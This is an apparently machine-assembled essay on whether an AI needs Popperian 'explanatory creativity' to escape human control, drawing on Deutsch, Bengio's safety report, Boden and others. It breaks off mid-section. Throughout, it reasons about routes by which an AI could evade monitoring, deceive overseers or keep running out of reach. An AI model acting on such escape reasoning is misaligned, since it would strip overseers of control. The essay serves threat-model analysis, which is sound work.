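# Whether an AI Must Be Able to Create New Explanations to Escape Human Control

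## What exactly is in dispute?

Loss of control means a state in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Experts disagree widely about how likely it is. Followers of the philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) and of the physicist David Deutsch, who extended Popper's theory of knowledge, have an unusual reason to doubt that every powerful AI could cause a loss of control. They argue that escaping people who are trying to stop you takes new ideas about why things happen, and that a system that cannot come up with such ideas will lose to people who can. Their critics reply that a machine might get far enough by combining existing human ideas, or by trying many things and keeping whatever works. The Popperian side calls its outlook fallibilism, the view that any belief may be mistaken, so knowledge grows by finding and correcting errors.

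The dispute is over the *necessity claim*, the claim that an AI cannot cause loss of control unless it has explanatory creativity. *Explanatory creativity* here means the ability to create knowledge of why something happens, when that knowledge was not already in one's data or design.

Explanatory creativity could make an AI far more dangerous without being necessary for loss of control, just as petrol makes a fire much worse but many fires burn without it. An AI that lacked this ability might do the damage some other way. The necessity claim could also be true and still give no comfort if some AI already has explanatory creativity, just as an ordinary fire needs oxygen but nearly every room is full of it. A single clear case of an AI causing loss of control without explanatory creativity would refute the claim. Evidence about whether current models can explain anything new bears only on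 whether those models meet the condition.

### What counts as losing control

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which governments initiated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park, gives the nearest thing to an official definition of loss of control. It applies the term only when general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be impossible or ruinously expensive. Everyday misbehaviour does not meet this definition. For example, one early chatbot threatened a user, which nobody had intended, but its developers could still change it or turn it off.

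Bengio and colleagues say an AI would escape human control only if it had the capabilities to undermine that control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gave it the opportunity. The necessity claim concerns only the capabilities. Bengio and colleagues list several that researchers have proposed, including carrying out long plans despite obstacles, deceiving people, inferring what people believe, recognizing a test as a test, evading monitoring, persuading, and making copies of itself. The list does not include creating explanations, but this is only limited evidence against the necessity claim. The list is openly incomplete, and a fallibilist can answer that nobody carries out a long plan against opposition without having to explain some unexpected events.

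The definition also covers more than one kind of event. In active loss of control, AI systems resist or evade the measures meant to contain them. In passive loss of control, people hand over so many decisions to AI systems, or rely on them so heavily, that they lose control. Bengio and colleagues limit their chapter on loss of control to the active kind and discuss over-reliance elsewhere. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts both kinds as loss of control and adds that people might also release a highly autonomous system on purpose. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because enough disruption would be sufficient to cause the loss.

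This matters a good deal for the necessity claim. "Escape" is a natural word for active loss of control, which fits the picture of an AI outwitting inventive opponents. That picture fits badly when nobody is opposing the AI. Under the wider definition, a defender of the necessity claim has to show that even a slow surrender of control by people requires explanatory creativity from the AI, which is much harder to show.

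### How knowledge grows, according to Popper

The other half of the necessity claim, the part about creating explanations, comes out of a particular theory of knowledge. Popper's version goes by the name of critical rationalism, and its central idea is that people guess their theories first and look for faults in them afterwards. Popper (1966), in *Objective Knowledge*, set it out as a scheme of four terms:

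P₁ → TT → EE → P₂

P₁ is a problem. TT is a tentative theory, or conjecture, a guess at the solution that nobody could have deduced from the available evidence. EE is error elimination, chiefly through criticism, which is any attempt to find fault with the conjecture by argument or test. P₂ is the new problem that the criticism reveals. Popper thought people should, where possible, propose several rival theories for the same problem and criticize each one. He also thought the distance between P₁ and P₂ was the best measure of progress. If P₂ is only P₁ restated, the theory has made little progress.

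One example of a problem is why winter comes back every year. An ancient Greek conjecture was that Hades abducted Persephone, the goddess of spring, and that her mother Demeter negotiated her release under a contract that obliged her to return to the underworld once a year. Demeter's sadness at each absence makes the world cold. One criticism is that if Demeter's sadness caused winter, it would be winter everywhere at the same time, but Australia is warm while Greece is cold. A rival conjecture is that the Earth's axis is tilted relative to its path round the sun, so each hemisphere gets the more direct sunlight for half the year. This explains why Australia and Greece have opposite seasons, but it raises the new problem of why the axis keeps pointing the same way while the Earth travels round the sun. The answer comes from the mechanics of spinning bodies, a subject far from what the Greeks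 were asking about winter.

The scheme has no step in which observations produce the theory. That step would be induction, the supposed inference from repeated experience to a general law, which Popper rejected. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume had argued that no number of observed cases logically supports a conclusion about unobserved ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper was unusual among modern philosophers in accepting Hume's argument outright, and he also held that scientists never actually use induction. They rely instead on an asymmetry, in that experience can refute a theory but cannot prove or supply one. For example, one warm January in Sydney refutes the theory that January is cold everywhere, which no number of cold Januaries could prove.

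Deutsch (2011) illustrates the point in *The Reach of Explanations*, the opening chapter of *The Beginning of Infinity*, with an imaginary astronomer in ancient Greece who has only known Mediterranean seasons. Extrapolating from experience, the astronomer would expect similar seasons wherever people live. Reasoning from the tilt of the Earth's axis, however, the astronomer would predict things unlike anything in that experience: six-month nights in the far north, a belt to the south with no seasons, and a region beyond it where summer and winter are reversed.

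*The Worldview of David Deutsch*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, accepts part of Popper's case but objects that it does not rule out evidence giving a theory positive support. A gap that matters more for machines is that Popper left the question of how people generate conjectures to psychologists, as Elton (2020) points out in *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience*. Popper's scheme therefore describes what a conjecture has to go through once it exists, but leaves largely open what sort of mechanism could produce one. Popper even applied the scheme to evolution, where species stumble on solutions to the problem of survival and the failures die out, so on his account natural selection solves problems without understanding anything.

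### What Deutsch adds

Popper's best-known test for a scientific theory was whether some observation could refute it. Deutsch points out that the Persephone myth about the seasons passes this test, because a trip to the southern hemisphere would have refuted it. Gamblers with hunches and prophets who give a date for the end of the world also have testable theories. So something other than testability must distinguish the explanation based on the Earth's tilt from the myth.

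Deutsch answers that a good explanation is *hard to vary*, meaning that its details can't be changed without ruining the explanation. Nearly every detail of the myth is replaceable, including the magic seed and the contract. Deutsch makes up a version in which Persephone escapes and takes revenge each year by blowing cold spring air into the underworld, which pushes warm air up into our world. This version reverses most of the story but accounts for the same facts. Norse myth instead attributes winter to the god Freyr's fortunes in a war against the cold. A believer in the Demeter myth who learns that Australia's seasons are reversed can say that the warmth Demeter drives away from herself goes south. The tilt theory can't be repaired this way. It would stop working if the moon replaced the sun, because the moon's position does not repeat once a year. If the two hemispheres had turned out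 to have winter at the same time, no small change could have saved the theory.

This property also explains what Deutsch calls reach, the ability of some explanations to solve problems their creators never had in mind. People first proposed the Earth's tilt to explain the sun's changing height in the sky, but axial tilt also explains the seasons, the midnight sun, and the weather on other planets. A farmer who sows in March because it has always worked has a useful rule of thumb, but he can't tell from the rule that it will fail in Argentina. *Explanatory knowledge* is knowledge of why something happens, as opposed to a rule or skill that merely works.

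Elton observed in 2020 that nobody had formalized hardness to vary, and that it makes sense only relative to some set of permitted variations, since enough additions and subtractions can turn any explanation into any other. Elton suggested two partial measures: how many different models fit the data equally well, and how much a model must change to fit new data. *The Worldview of David Deutsch* likens hardness to vary to a rather subjective form of Occam's razor, the old preference for simpler theories. Deutsch had denied this on the grounds that "Demeter did it" is as simple as could be, yet one can vary it endlessly. That seems right, but the complaint about subjectivity is harder to answer. It matters in practice because two people can look at the same output from an AI and disagree about whether it is a good explanation, with no agreed procedure for settling it.

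The last of Deutsch's ideas is the *universal explainer*, a being that can, in principle, create any explanation. Deutsch holds that this is the only kind of person, whether born or built. *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) starts from the premise that all thinking is computation. Any computer with a certain basic set of operations can imitate any other, given enough time and memory. The paper concludes that human brains can think anything that a thinking machine could, and that better hardware can even out the differences in speed and memory. The step from universal computation to universal *explanation* is the contestable one, because a computer may be able to run any program, but somebody still has to find the program that creates explanations.

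Having the capacity to create explanations is also different from using it. Deutsch writes that people with brains anatomically like those of modern astronomers looked at the sky for thousands of generations without learning anything about what the stars were. Failure to explain something is therefore weak evidence that a person or machine lacks the capacity.

The term artificial general intelligence (AGI) causes confusion here because people define it differently. For Deutsch, an AGI is a universal explainer, and therefore a person. Most others mean a system that matches people across most cognitive work. A machine could meet their definition and still, in Deutsch's view, be far from meeting his. In TNO's interview *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022), he called AI and AGI "almost the opposite" of one another, because people want an AI to do what its programmers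 set it to do, while nobody can specify an AGI's answers in advance.

### Four ways to reach a solution

Much of the dispute is about how a system arrived at an answer. Suppose the problem is to predict where a planet will appear in the sky on a given night.

One can look up a planet's future position in an almanac, which prints positions for years ahead. This works well if somebody has already calculated them.

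If the almanac stops a year too soon, recombination may be enough. Recombination means making something new by joining parts that are already known. Suppose one book gives the orbit of Mars, another gives the orbit of the Earth, and a third gives the geometry that turns two orbits into a line of sight. Using only these three parts, one can calculate a position that appears in none of the books.

A third method is optimization, which means searching for whatever scores highest on a given measure. In 1801 the astronomer Piazzi made 22 observations of Ceres, then thought to be a planet, before it vanished into the sun's glare. Habaraduwa (2024), in *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations*, recounts how Carl Friedrich Gauss found where it would reappear by adjusting six numbers in an equation until the orbit it described fit Piazzi's observations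 as closely as possible. Whatever a search uses to judge which candidates are better is called the *evaluator*, and Gauss used the error between predicted and observed positions. A machine's evaluator may be a proof checker, a suite of software tests, a reward or a person's verdict.

Finally, one can create a new explanation. Habaraduwa credits Johannes Kepler with this, since Gauss relied on his laws of planetary motion. Isaac Newton's theory of gravity may be a clearer example, because it explains why the orbits have the shape they do. A fallibilist would insist that, before Newton, no table contained that idea and no score could have guided a search to it step by step.

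The boundaries are less clear than the planetary examples suggest. Gauss's six numbers came from Kepler's laws, so he was optimizing within a space that someone else's explanation had defined. In the interview with TNO, Deutsch makes the same objection to AI systems that find patterns in data. He says programmers have already put in the crucial knowledge, perhaps unintentionally, by deciding which data are relevant. A critic can reply that Ceres appeared where Gauss had predicted, and that for many purposes, including harmful ones, an accurate prediction is all anyone needs.

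Recombination and creation are even harder to distinguish, because Deutsch himself writes that human minds create theories by "rearranging, combining, altering and adding to existing ideas". Globes, leaning poles and slanting sunlight, for example, were all familiar before anyone used them to explain winter. Deutsch adds that the thinker intends to improve on the existing ideas, which suggests that a new explanation differs from a clever assembly of old parts in the problem the thinker is trying to solve and the criticism the result has to survive. If so, seeing a machine combine known ideas is not enough to show that it lacks explanatory creativity, because one would also have to know what governed the combining.

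### How present systems are made

Developers use optimization at almost every stage of building today's leading AI systems. As Bengio and colleagues describe it, developers begin with pretraining, in which they run billions or trillions of examples of text and other material through a neural network, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the network's internal connections whenever its output is wrong. For text, the task is mostly to predict what comes next. The resulting network has absorbed a large share of what people have written, which makes it very good at retrieval and recombination. Developers then refine it, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well and makes similar ones more likely. Sometimes the score reflects human preferences. In mathematics and programming, a checker can often supply the score automatically, and this kind of training has helped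 to produce models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Finally, developers add software that lets the model plan, search the web, run code and use other tools over many steps, and people call the resulting system an agent.

That description doesn't settle whether the finished system can do more than its training method suggests. Evolution is also a crude selection process, yet it produced the brains that thought of the tilt.

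Machine-learning researchers have their own word for part of what fallibilists are after. A process is *open-ended* if it keeps producing new and worthwhile results with no fixed goal or final set of possibilities. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, turned this loose idea into a definition that refers to an observer. The observer watches a system produce a series of things, which they call artifacts, and tries to predict the later ones from the earlier. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the artifacts up to time t, and E for the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if two conditions hold:

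- Novelty: for every t and every T > t there is some T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. However much the observer has seen, something harder to predict lies further ahead.
- Learnability: for every T, whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Seeing more of the past always makes a given later artifact easier to predict.

A television showing random static fails on novelty, since an observer soon learns the statistics of static. A television that keeps switching to arbitrary new kinds of noise fails on learnability, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, passes both tests because during training it kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that experts could learn from. Hughes and colleagues judged in 2024 that language models trained on a fixed body of data did not pass for any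 observer able to model that data. They added that a model might still recombine concepts in an open-ended way if something outside it checked which results were valid.

They cite Deutsch with approval and expect that a superhuman intelligence would eventually have to create and refute explanatory knowledge of its own, but their definition of open-endedness does not require this. AlphaGo had a fixed goal, to win at Go, and it qualifies as open-ended without having explained anything. Deutsch sees a chess program as a clear example of a machine that cannot have a new idea, because its designers improved it by narrowing its search ever more tightly around winning. A system can therefore surprise people indefinitely within some domain and still lack what Deutsch means by creativity. A large part of the disagreement is about whether that kind of surprise would be enough to defeat human control.

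### Three answers

The first answer is that an AI must be able to create new explanations to escape human control. Its proponents argue that people can always respond to a threat with ideas that were not in any AI's training data, so a system limited to retrieval, recombination and optimization will eventually meet an obstacle it cannot overcome. For their answer to be correct, this must be true of every route to loss of control.

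Others argue that an AI could escape human control without being able to create new explanations. People already know a great deal about deception, computer security and persuasion, and a fast system with good feedback might combine and refine that knowledge more quickly than people can respond. One workable route would be enough to show that the ability isn't necessary, but it would have to work against people who notice what is happening and adapt.

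The third answer is that an AI would need to create new explanations for only some routes to escape. It might need them to overcome a determined and inventive defence, but might not need any if people had gradually stopped supervising it. The difficulty for this view is working out which routes require new explanations and how likely each route is.

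## Why do fallibilists think an uncreative AI cannot escape?

Deutsch is fairly relaxed about the AI systems people have now. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, a podcast conversation with the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, he compared their safety to that of driverless cars: the public argues about how many deaths it will tolerate, and engineers then build to that standard. He thought the most plausible AI catastrophe was a slave revolt by AGIs, which in his sense of the term are people and would have good reason to rebel. His followers have turned this outlook into an argument that a lesser system could not escape at all. It runs roughly like this:

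1. An AI can escape only by defeating people who are trying to keep control of it, and those people can create new knowledge.
2. A struggle of that kind keeps raising problems whose solutions nobody can list in advance.
3. An AI without explanatory creativity can find solutions only within the range that its makers or its data gave it, so sooner or later it gets stuck and the people do not.
4. Present AI has no explanatory creativity, and nobody can program that ability before understanding how it works.

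Deutsch argues that uncreative machines have a limited range and that building creative ones will take a philosophical breakthrough. He also says that nobody can list solutions in advance, but he was discussing scientific and technical progress. His followers applied this point to a struggle between machines and people, and supplied most of the argument's first step. The first three steps make up the claim that an AI must be able to create new explanations to escape human control, and the fourth applies that claim to present systems.

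### Will people find an answer in time?

Deutsch gives a historical reason to expect that people who resist such an AI would win. He told Pinker that people in the Enlightenment discovered what Popper called traditions of criticism, which let people challenge accepted ideas without tearing their society apart, and that progress has been exponential ever since. In *David Deutsch*, another podcast interview, Patel says he understands this to mean that creative, optimistic societies will invent protective technologies faster than static, totalitarian ones invent destructive ones. Patel had put this to the economist Tyler Cowen, who said that it might be so, but that destroying things is far easier than building them.

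An AI would not have to out-invent its opponents if it could do irreparable damage with less knowledge than they need to prevent it. Another problem is that people can leave their creativity unused for a very long time, as Deutsch's prehistoric stargazers did. In his 2019 essay, Deutsch blames cultures that suppressed anything new. The people in charge of an AI could likewise fail to use their creativity during the few weeks that matter, if they were complacent or had no authority to act. So the opening step is believable only about people who are paying attention and can act on their ideas.

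### The machine that could not think of uranium

Deutsch asked Pinker to imagine someone in 1900 wondering what knowledge it would take to produce as much electricity as people wanted in 2000. Physicists had just discovered radioactivity and knew that it involved a lot of energy, but nobody would have said that the answer lay in the properties of the uranium atom. If engineers in 1900 had built a machine to solve the problem and restricted it to the kinds of knowledge that seemed relevant, it could not have thought of uranium and would never have invented nuclear power. Deutsch added that the knowledge needed to win the Second World War included pure mathematics and crossword-solving. The war is more like an AI's attempt to escape than the electricity problem is, because it involved an enemy.

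The uranium example doesn't show that an uncreative AI is bound to fail, because for that to be true, every adequate solution would have to lie outside its range, not just one good one. Nuclear power supplied only about a sixth of the world's electricity in 2000. Most of the rest came from burning fuel and damming rivers, and power stations were already doing both in 1900. A machine with no information about uranium could have supplied most of the electricity by building more of what already existed.

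Deutsch's answer is that every avenue eventually leads outside the original range. In Walker's transcript he says that "small amounts of progress always run into a dead end". Coal fits this well enough, since its carbon dioxide became a problem that almost nobody in 1900 was trying to solve. But his claim gives no timescale, and an escape may have to succeed only once, whereas people need electricity indefinitely. A dead end that the AI would reach in ten years doesn't help people who lose control of it in the first ten weeks.

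Some followers put the point more strongly than Deutsch does. *AGI isn't close*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, holds that AI on its own cannot solve problems that have not yet existed. That can't be right as stated, because chess engines find good moves in new positions. Deutsch described to Patel a wolf chasing a rabbit through a forest. The wolf gets round each tree, though it has never seen that pattern of trees before, because its genes carry a very sophisticated program for doing so. Deutsch denies that this takes any creativity. An uncreative system can therefore cope with new situations of a kind its program already covers. The fallibilist has to show that people can keep producing new *kinds* of situation, which is much harder than producing new situations of a familiar kind.

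Pinker also saw no reason why a problem-solver's goals could not stay fixed, like a thermostat's, though he granted that it might need unlimited knowledge. Deutsch replied that a creative system has to choose between approaches (in 1900, between steam engines, electrochemistry and solar energy) and that choosing requires values that the system can revise. If he is right, the brilliant machine of the usual warnings, whose only goal is to make paperclips, is impossible, because it would be either creative enough to revise that goal or too rigid to get past an unexpected obstacle. In Walker's transcript, Pinker remains unconvinced, with some reason. An engineer can compare steam with solar power by asking which gives more electricity for the money, without questioning the wish for electricity. Deutsch's example shows that intermediate aims must be open to revision, but not that the final aim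 must be.

### Is escaping more like chess or more like inventing the smartphone?

Deutsch's main example of a limited range is the chess engine, whose search has become ever narrower. The possible continuations from any position form a finite tree, but the tree is too big to search completely, so the program searches only branches likely to lead to checkmate or at least a draw. Deutsch attributes every improvement in chess programs since Alan Turing's 1948 design to this narrowing. Unlike a person, the engine can't choose an interesting move over a winning one or stop to invent another game. Deutsch writes that this disability "is the very means by which it plays chess".

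But he generalizes too far when he says that all the work that made AI more capable went into narrowing what it could consider. The developers of today's language models did nearly the opposite when they trained a single network on text about almost everything. A narrow range also doesn't make a machine weak. Chess engines beat the most creative players because the rules limit those players to moves the engine can search. A player might do better by switching the computer off, but the rules don't allow it.

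Patel asked about a case with fewer rules, a program trained on financial history and told to make a trillion dollars on the stock market. He suggested that it would be very powerful even though it wouldn't be an AGI. Deutsch answered that the value would come from the designer's idea. Somebody who invents the paperclip can make a fortune, and nobody gives the paperclip the credit. If somebody built a simple machine for arbitrage (profiting from price differences) and had it look for more complicated trades than anyone else was attempting, the money would come from the designer's idea of how to search.

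Patel objected that this describes the programs of the 1990s. AlphaZero, a later system that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, started as an almost blank network. Patel argued that if a blank network learned to trade, the AI could be said to have worked out the trades. Deutsch said that this was possible in chess but not in the economy, where most value comes from new knowledge. His example was the smartphone, which somebody thought would be good to have when most people thought it would not work. He held that an AGI could have had that idea but no lesser AI could.

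Deutsch's point about the trading program settles who deserves the credit, but not what the program can do. If a program escaped human control using someone else's idea, the escape would be no less worrying.

Escaping human control seems partly like playing chess and partly like inventing the smartphone. Chess has fixed rules and a clear result, so a program can improve by playing millions of practice games. Nobody could have scored half-formed ideas for a smartphone in that way, because customers did not yet know that they wanted one. An escaping AI's aim can be as definite as checkmate, for example to keep running where nobody can switch it off. Some of the obstacles are technical, and an AI could practise on similar ones and see at once whether it had succeeded. But the people trying to stop it are not limited to a fixed set of moves. They can disconnect a building, pass a law, or go back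 to running something important on paper, and an AI cannot practise against a countermeasure that nobody has thought of yet. The longer an escape takes, the more time people have to think of new countermeasures, so an escape that takes years is less like chess and more like inventing the smartphone.

### Can mathematics show that a model is confined?

In the academic paper *Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy, and implications for science*, Velthoven and Marcus (2024) try to strengthen the claim about limited range. They say current AI calculates but does not formulate new scientific explanations, like physicists who follow the motto "shut up and calculate" and decline to ask how the quantum world works. They also compare it to a chicken imagined by the philosopher Bertrand Russell. The farmer feeds the chicken every day, so it expects food whenever it sees him, until the day he comes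 to kill it.

An AI that had learned from records how people behave might be as unprepared as the chicken if people did something unprecedented. But an existing explanation would have been enough to warn the chicken from the start. Every farmer knows why people keep chickens, and books explain it. The example supports the fallibilist only if the farmer does something that no book describes.

Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, tries to derive the limit from the way developers build language models. A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Write A for the layout of its network, V for its list of tokens and L for the longest text it can take in at once. Let θ stand for one particular setting of all the adjustable connection strengths, and Θ(A) for all the settings that the layout allows. Each setting gives a rule, p_θ, for how likely each possible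 next token is after the tokens x₁ to xₜ₋₁. Whatever happens in training, the model will be one member of this family:

H(A, V, L) = { p_θ( · | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) : θ ∈ Θ(A) }

Training moves θ within H but never enlarges H, and neither does giving the model more computing time to answer a question. Thomas concludes that some errors cannot be corrected by any amount of training, because nothing in H expresses the better idea. To correct them, somebody has to change the system from outside, for example by lengthening L or adding an external memory.

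Mistaking correlation for cause can be an error of this sort. Barometers fall before storms, but weather records alone cannot show whether the falling barometer causes the storm or low air pressure causes both. To find out, someone has to push the needle down by hand and see whether a storm follows. Thomas argues that a system that has only observed cannot in general work out what would happen if it intervened.

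The formula is correct, but less follows from it than Thomas wants. H is closed in roughly the way an alphabet is, and Newton wrote out his theory of gravity in a fixed set of letters and symbols. An explanation short enough to fit into L is a string of tokens that some setting of θ could make likely, so a fixed H doesn't stop a model from stating a new explanation. The formula leaves open whether anything would ever lead the model to one. Besides, the systems people worry about are agents, which can do more than watch. An agent can run a program and see what happens, which is a way of pushing the needle, and it may keep notes that serve as an external memory. Engineers gave it those abilities, but that again only affects who deserves the credit.

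Thomas also distinguishes *intelligence*, how efficiently a system creates explanatory knowledge, from *competence*, the ability to use such knowledge to solve problems. He thinks many modern AI systems have high competence and low intelligence. Someone who rejects the necessity claim could agree with this and ask why competence would not be enough for escape.

### Is creativity all or nothing?

The argument so far has assumed that a system either has explanatory creativity or lacks it, and some fallibilists think this is literally true. In 2017 *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence*, a post on LessWrong, argued that nothing can be a partial "universal knowledge creator", roughly what Deutsch means by a universal explainer. A thing can create any knowledge or none. The post gave two reasons. First, a partly universal device is harder to make than a fully universal one,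 which is why washing machines contain general-purpose chips. Second, guessing and criticizing have no natural limits, so it would be hard to restrict them to some problems only. The post concluded that AI would arrive in a single jump, and that the Go program AlphaGo was no step towards it because its programmers had supplied the knowledge.

Commenters offered AlphaZero, which had just mastered chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), as a counterexample. The post's defenders replied that self-play works for chess but not for poetry, and that the programmers, not AlphaZero, knew this. They asked to see results in chemistry, political campaigning or knitting. Another commenter cited Adam and Eve, two robot scientists that studied yeast. The robots generated hypotheses, designed experiments that could refute as many of them as possible, and ran the experiments in an automated laboratory. They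 rediscovered parts of cell biology, and later versions made new discoveries about a number of genes, but they will never learn unrelated skills such as playing the piano.

Someone also mentioned orcas that strand themselves briefly on beaches to catch seal pups. Only two pods are known to do it, and there is evidence that adults teach it to their young. A defender of the post still guessed that the cause was genetic. By then one critic was complaining that nothing could refute the position, because its supporters would attribute any clever behaviour to flexibility in an inborn program. Deutsch does somewhat better with a similar case, because he at least makes a claim that one can check. Patel asked him about a cat that climbs onto a counter and jumps at a door handle to open the door. Deutsch said that a program for jumping onto branches could also work on handles, but that such programs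 lack the concept of making matters worse for a moment in order to get free, which is why a dog stuck in a bush just shakes itself.

*The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence* also had a test, which its defenders spelled out in the debate. They would accept a machine as universal if it created knowledge in several unrelated fields. But a machine that created knowledge in just one field would refute the all-or-nothing claim, and Adam seems to be such a machine unless its designers get the credit for everything it found.

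The washing machine is also an awkward example. Deutsch told Pinker that washing machines half a century ago ran on custom electronics that could do nothing else. Those circuits washed clothes without being universal. Universal computers were a great leap, but many useful limited machines came before them. Similarly, there may be a threshold above which a system can in principle explain anything, and various systems below it that can explain a few things. One commenter asked how big a domain can be, and whether all of reality could count as one. A machine whose domain included computer networks, money and human psychology would still have a limited range, but that limit would give people little protection.

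Fallibilists can drop the claim that creativity is all-or-nothing and still hold that an AI needs creativity to escape. Dropping it may even strengthen their case for reassurance. If creativity comes in one jump, a machine that produced even one minor new explanation could in principle explain anything, and fallibilists would immediately lose their reason to think it could not escape. A machine with only a little creativity may still be unable to escape if creativity comes in degrees.

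### Does somebody have to understand creativity before building it?

In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, Deutsch wrote that AGI research had made no progress in six decades and that the whole problem was philosophical. Programmers normally start by specifying what they want a program to do. *Creative blocks*, a LessWrong post about the essay, quotes his view that the special ability of human brains "cannot be specified" in that way. For example, if you could give a program a list of acceptable explanations of dark matter, the unseen stuff that physicists invoke to explain how galaxies move, you would already have created those explanations yourself. Velthoven and Marcus say that somebody must first find out how people formulate and criticize explanations. They cite Deutsch's comparison with skyscrapers, which will not start to fly however tall we build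 them.

Critics reply that nobody understands how people use language or prove theorems either, yet machines now do both. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reported in November that AI had helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, though people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.

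Thomas argues that such systems seem more creative than they are because the person talking to a language model supplies the conjectures, chooses the questions, spots the mistakes and keeps only the good answers. The insight is largely the person's, and other people see only the conversations that went well. This explanation is plausible for a chat, but it becomes less plausible as a system does more of the guessing and checking by itself.

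A bigger problem for the claim is that evolution produced creative brains before anyone understood creativity. Deutsch considers evolving an AGI from a population of ape-like programs in a virtual world. He objects that, if it succeeded, it would be the most immoral experiment in history because of the suffering along the way, but he doesn't say it couldn't succeed.

Deutsch objects to training a program by rewarding high scores. He thinks people would recognize an AGI when they saw one, but that this would not help them create one. That is a fair reason to expect difficulty, but training might produce creativity while rewarding something else, as evolution did on Deutsch's own account. He argues that early humans gained almost nothing from innovation, because there was hardly any. They benefited instead from copying their elders, and you can't copy complicated behaviour well without guessing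 what it is for. Language models also begin by learning to imitate people. Deutsch denied in 2019 that any AI could imitate in the way that early humans did, and it would be rash to assume that imitation has made language models creative too. But if his account of human origins is right, this is hard to rule out.

His estimate of how much is missing is not reassuring either. In the Oxford Martin School version of the essay, he reasons that since humans have this ability and apes do not, the information for it must fit into the small genetic difference between us and chimpanzees, so perhaps only one idea is missing. The inference is shaky, because the human genes may only add one last part to many that apes already have. If it is sound, though, one good idea could end the protection that people get from AI's lack of creativity.

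When Pinker said that ChatGPT had written a pretty creative poem about electrons, Deutsch answered that even a calculator can produce a number nobody has ever seen. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that he would be convinced a future model was creative if it solved quantum gravity, a famous open problem in physics, and explained why it had picked that problem and how it had solved it. Hardly any human could pass that test, yet Deutsch regards humans in general as universal explainers, so a machine could also have that ability long before it passed.

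### The version that holds up best

An AI that cannot create explanations is most likely to lose if it has to evade human control for a long time. If people have noticed what it is doing and still have the power to act, they can change anything they like, including things nobody had thought of as part of the struggle. Each such change makes the AI's knowledge of past human behaviour less useful. It can fall back on old methods or try things roughly at random, but when something new defeats it, it cannot work out why, and its opponents can make sure that every failure sets it back badly. People can work out why their own attempts failed, so they should improve faster and eventually win.

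A person can accept this claim and still think that creativity comes in degrees, that training might produce it by accident, or that some AI already has it. The claim covers only long struggles against people who are aware of the danger. Even then, it could be wrong if people lost the power to respond before the AI met anything really new. It could also be wrong because people have already written a great deal about why plans fail and how opponents adapted to sabotage and fraud, so an AI that could not create an explanation could often look one up. A fallibilist has to argue that existing explanations would stop being enough for the AI while people could still respond.

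## How far can recombination and selection go without understanding?

An AI that can't create new explanations can still look up old ones. It can also combine old ideas in new ways, and try many candidates and keep the ones that do best, without knowing why any of them work. The fallibilist argument is strong if these methods can go only a little beyond what people have already written, but if they can solve almost any problem, an AI may have little need for new explanations.

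### Does recombination differ in kind from creation?

Margaret Boden's *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) divides creativity into three types. *Combinational* creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump. *Exploratory* creativity stays within an accepted style of thinking and finds things that its rules allow but nobody has produced yet, such as a new fugue. *Transformational* creativity changes the rules themselves, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. Boden's example is the chemist Friedrich von Kekulé, who dropped the rule that organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms with two loose ends. This allowed him to propose that benzene is a ring, which opened up a branch of chemistry.

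Boden doesn't draw a sharp enough line between exploration and transformation for a fallibilist to argue that machines combine and explore while only people transform. Any change of rule, however trivial, allows something that wasn't possible before, so somebody has to judge whether the change goes deep enough to count as transformation. She also points out that even Mozart, Crick and Watson spent most of their time exploring.

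Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, further weakens the distinction between exploring and transforming. He separates three things: the rules that define what counts as a possible molecule (or sonata, or proof), the technique a particular person uses to move among the possibilities, and the standard by which people value the results. Kekulé changed the rules about molecules but not the standard, since chemists still asked whether a structure accounted for their data. Because one can write rules down, one can search among possible sets of rules much as one searches among molecules, which makes transforming a kind of exploring one level up. Boden replies that exploring leaves all the starting rules alone, while transforming alters some of them. That is true, but both are still searches, even if one searches through different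 things in each.

Wiggins helps the fallibilist by adding that a creator must be aware of its rules, in some sense, to transform them deliberately. He classes a lucky accident as mere serendipity. Someone who stumbles on the benzene ring has still discovered it, but if they don't know which rule they broke, they don't know where to look for the next discovery.

Boden argues that combining ideas, which people find easiest, is the hardest of the three kinds of creativity for a machine. A computer can join stored concepts endlessly, but it is hard to make many of the results worth having. A program called JAPE made punning riddles from a network of more than 30,000 words, linked by meaning, sound and spelling. In one of its better riddles, a depressed train is a low-comotive. By contrast, Macbeth's image of sleep knitting up a ravelled sleeve works because we know that people knit to mend things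 as well as to make them, and that sleep mends a worried mind. Boden wrote in 2009 that no AI had an ordinary adult's stock of associations. Language models have since learned much of it from human writing, so that obstacle is much smaller now, but her worry about whether a machine can tell a good combination from a bad one remains.

She also distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. An AI trying to escape would not need an idea that is new in history, because an old trick could work if the people in charge failed to think of it in time.

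### Every idea is a string of symbols

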